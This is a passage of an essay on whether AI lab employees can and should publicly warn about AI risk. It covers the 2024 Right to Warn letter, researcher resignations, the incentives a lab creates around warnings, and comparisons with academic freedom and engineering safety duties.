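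Hammond was unfair to Kokotajlo, who had already risked most of his family's wealth to keep his right to criticise OpenAI. His advice also fails to distinguish opinions from confidential facts. Signatories who published internal test results would have broken their contracts, and a book deal would have done little to help them if they faced a court order. But by June 2024 most former OpenAI staff were free to give opinions and discuss public facts, and they could have used those to make a much more detailed argument.

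Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times that day was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The same day, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence. Newton thought it gave a more complete view of the problem and used it as an example of how much an insider could say. But a forecast is easier to write from public sources than an account of what went wrong inside a company, so the paper only partly answers the signatories' complaint.

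### What changed afterwards

AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped using most of the agreements that the first commitment targets, although OpenAI had announced its change before the letter came out. OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held responded to the letter by citing a 24-hour line for anonymous concerns, which had been running since April 2024. Google didn't answer reporters' questions.

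A company hotline does not meet the second commitment, which also requires a route to regulators and independent experts. Ziegler told CNN that it was hard to judge from outside how seriously OpenAI took its safety promises.

The letter also influenced the law. The experts who advised California before it passed SB 53 mentioned the signatories' demands in their report, and AIWI links the affair to Senator Grassley's federal bill and to a bill in Michigan. It is hard to say how much of this came from the letter and how much from the scandal over OpenAI's exit papers a few weeks earlier. Neither the laws nor the labs' published policies go as far as the fourth commitment.

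Signing doesn't appear to have ended anyone's career. According to AIWI, Nanda still runs a research team at Google DeepMind, Hilton heads the Alignment Research Center, and Kokotajlo runs a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Saunders told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. He and Ziegler now work at Anthropic. All five signed by name. The four anonymous OpenAI employees presumably had more to fear, and what happened to them isn't public.

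### Whether a dissenter can resign

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss AI's risks more openly (Fortune, 2023). He praised Google's conduct but said he wanted to speak without considering how his words affected the company. That month he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed it too, while running OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So Hinton didn't have to leave Google to say that AI could kill everyone, but leaving meant he no longer had to think about his employer when he said it.

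Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, gained more freedom to speak by resigning in May 2024. He then wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His role had left him well placed to judge the company's priorities, but he could hardly have published that criticism and kept running the team.

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026, after two years as a researcher, because of advertising rather than extinction risk. According to KFGO, a North Dakota radio station, she wrote in a New York Times essay that she had "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT and saw "a potential for manipulating users". The advertising plan was public, so secrecy wasn't the main obstacle to writing about it, but few companies would let an employee attack a new product in a national newspaper. In the same week, an OpenAI engineer wrote on X about feeling "the existential threat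 that AI is posing", apparently without leaving the company. It was apparently easier for an employee to express a general fear about AI than to object to one of the company's sources of revenue.

Coxon's case allows the closest comparison, because Hubinger publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone but stayed in his job. Coxon also wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be part of the remedy. Hubinger, however, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. Going by these four cases, resigning does little to help people say that AI is dangerous, but it helps a good deal if they want to blame a particular company or product.

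Researchers who resign still can't share confidential evidence, because their promises of secrecy continue. Coxon's posts reported a general mood but gave no test results. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon hadn't said what people should do about the danger. Coxon made a more specific proposal at a Stanford event in November, and he needed no confidential information to make it. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that he proposed using no more than 5 percent of AI computing power for training, with an international body monitoring chips to enforce the limit.

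What researchers give up by leaving varies a lot. Hinton was near the end of his career and already famous. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so he lost his influence at OpenAI but kept access to frontier models. Coxon left the industry two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, though he told Mills that he still held equity in OpenAI. By November he felt he was "still shouting into the wind".

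Former insiders' knowledge also goes out of date. In September, Coxon could describe what colleagues had said that month. In November, he told the Stanford audience that labs "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of staff. By then he was judging the motives behind announcements he had watched from outside, so his opinion deserved less weight than his earlier reports.

If he was right about the exodus, the threat of resignation restrains a lab more than any single resignation does, and only current employees can make that threat. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), asked whether Coxon would have done more good by staying to help Anthropic with its safety problems. He was training models rather than working on safety, so by staying he would also have helped speed up the work he feared. But departures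 leave the remaining dissenters with fewer allies. If 40 of a lab's 100 researchers are worried and 20 of those 40 quit, the worried share falls from 40 percent to 25 percent.

Leaving a lab doesn't end questions about a researcher's motives either. In a reply quoted by Osterhout (2026) in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach such a firm conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had told Mills he had been there four months, and he had worked at OpenAI before that. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, called the resignation part of an orchestrated media campaign by a movement Coxon had belonged to before he joined either lab, but accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. A person can plan publicity for a sincere warning, so the charge has little bearing on whether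 Coxon was right.

A researcher who disagrees with the company can therefore resign and state their opinions, but they still can't publish the evidence and soon lose access to new evidence. The option to resign is thus not a general defence of company control.

### The same warning from three people

Suppose a junior engineer, a head of safety and a company lobbyist at the same lab each post this sentence on a personal account: "The leading labs are moving faster than they can safely manage."

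The lab's control over what its lobbyist says is easy to defend. It pays the lobbyist to present its position to lawmakers, who couldn't tell which statements to rely on if the lobbyist regularly contradicted that position outside work. Even a strong supporter of independence could accept that a lobbyist who wants to do this should find another job. Because the lobbyist is paid to speak for the lab, a warning the lab has asked for is poor evidence of danger.

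The lab has the least to fear from the engineer's post, because few readers will mistake it for company policy. But the engineer may work on something unrelated to safety, and then the public learns little from the post.

The head of safety is the difficult case because the public most needs this person's judgement, but their words can also do the lab the most harm with customers, investors and courts. If a rule let a company restrict staff in proportion to the damage they could do, the company would silence the best-informed people first.

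The case of Coxon and Hubinger comes fairly close to this comparison. Bremmer could dismiss Coxon as a newcomer, but nobody could say that of Hubinger, the head of alignment science. paddo thinks Coxon's posts spread so widely because Hubinger and other current staff confirmed them. That is a guess, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported more than 100 million views overnight, so some of the reach may have come before most readers saw the replies. It is easier to accept that Hubinger's agreement made the warning more credible.

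### A lab that likes warnings

In a hypothetical lab, the leaders believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that they are the most responsible people to build it. Employees who warn about catastrophe get promoted and appear on podcasts. The lab has no rule against criticism, and outsiders admire its openness.

If researchers at this lab gain from sounding worried whatever their tests find, another worried post is weak evidence of danger, even if it is sincere. 404 Media reports that many critics of real labs think talk of danger is self-serving because it makes AI companies look more valuable and powerful. Coxon anticipated this criticism by writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

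Anthropic's reaction is open to both interpretations. Four days after the resignation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, which Coxon welcomed as "a substantial step". The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo argued that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, because he accepted Coxon's account of the danger but rejected a halt to training. But a chief executive can sincerely share a fear and disagree about the remedy, and many companies would have attacked Coxon instead.

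Some reassuring opinions wouldn't suit the imaginary lab either. An employee might argue that the danger is exaggerated and that the lab is frightening people to win favourable regulation. Saunders wrote that employees' praise sounds insincere if praise is all they can offer in public. Their warnings would sound insincere too if the lab would punish someone for being reassuring.

### Professors and engineers

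Universities offer one model for protecting speech. In 1940, American professors and colleges agreed on a statement of principles that is still the standard account of academic freedom. It covers research and teaching, and under it universities also shouldn't censor or discipline professors for what they say as citizens. In return, professors should be accurate, show restraint and make clear that they don't speak for the university. The professors' association added in 1964 that a university shouldn't dismiss a professor for an opinion expressed as a citizen unless the opinion clearly shows the professor is unfit for the job.

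That test would work quite well for the Saturday post. Believing that AI has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe doesn't make someone unfit to test models, and neither does calling a lab reckless. Private universities grant academic freedom through their contracts and policies, so a lab could adopt the same rule without a new law.

The part about research is harder to apply to a lab. A university exists to produce public knowledge and usually loses nothing when a rival reads a professor's paper, whereas a lab may lose its lead or give away something dangerous by publishing. Academic freedom also depends on tenure, which requires a university to show good cause before dismissing a professor, normally after a hearing before other academics. An at-will researcher has no such hearing, and her fitness may be judged by the managers she criticised.

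In engineering, raising safety concerns is a duty rather than a freedom. Under the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, members must "hold paramount" the public's safety. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. This duty applies even to engineers who would rather keep quiet, and it can help those who speak, because they can tell their managers that their profession requires it.

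The duty has limits even in engineering. Many American states let engineers at manufacturing companies work without a licence, so no licensing board can punish them for ignoring the code. A duty to tell an authority is also not a duty to tell the public. And notifying the client may achieve nothing. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger because cold weather could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA, the client, heard the objection, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven astronauts died the next day.

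The Thiokol engineers objected to a particular launch because of a particular part. An AI researcher with a failed monitoring test is in a similar position and could reasonably have the same kind of duty to report it. Hubinger's estimate is harder to fit into the code. No engineer would approve a bridge with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, but Hubinger was talking about systems that don't exist yet and that several companies may build, so he had no single design to refuse to sign. According to Gold and colleagues, he also pointed out that Anthropic's risk report describes present AI as unlikely to gain that kind of power. Bridge engineers also have agreed methods for calculating whether a structure will stand, while two equally qualified AI researchers can look at the same results and disagree about the chance of catastrophe by a factor of a hundred.
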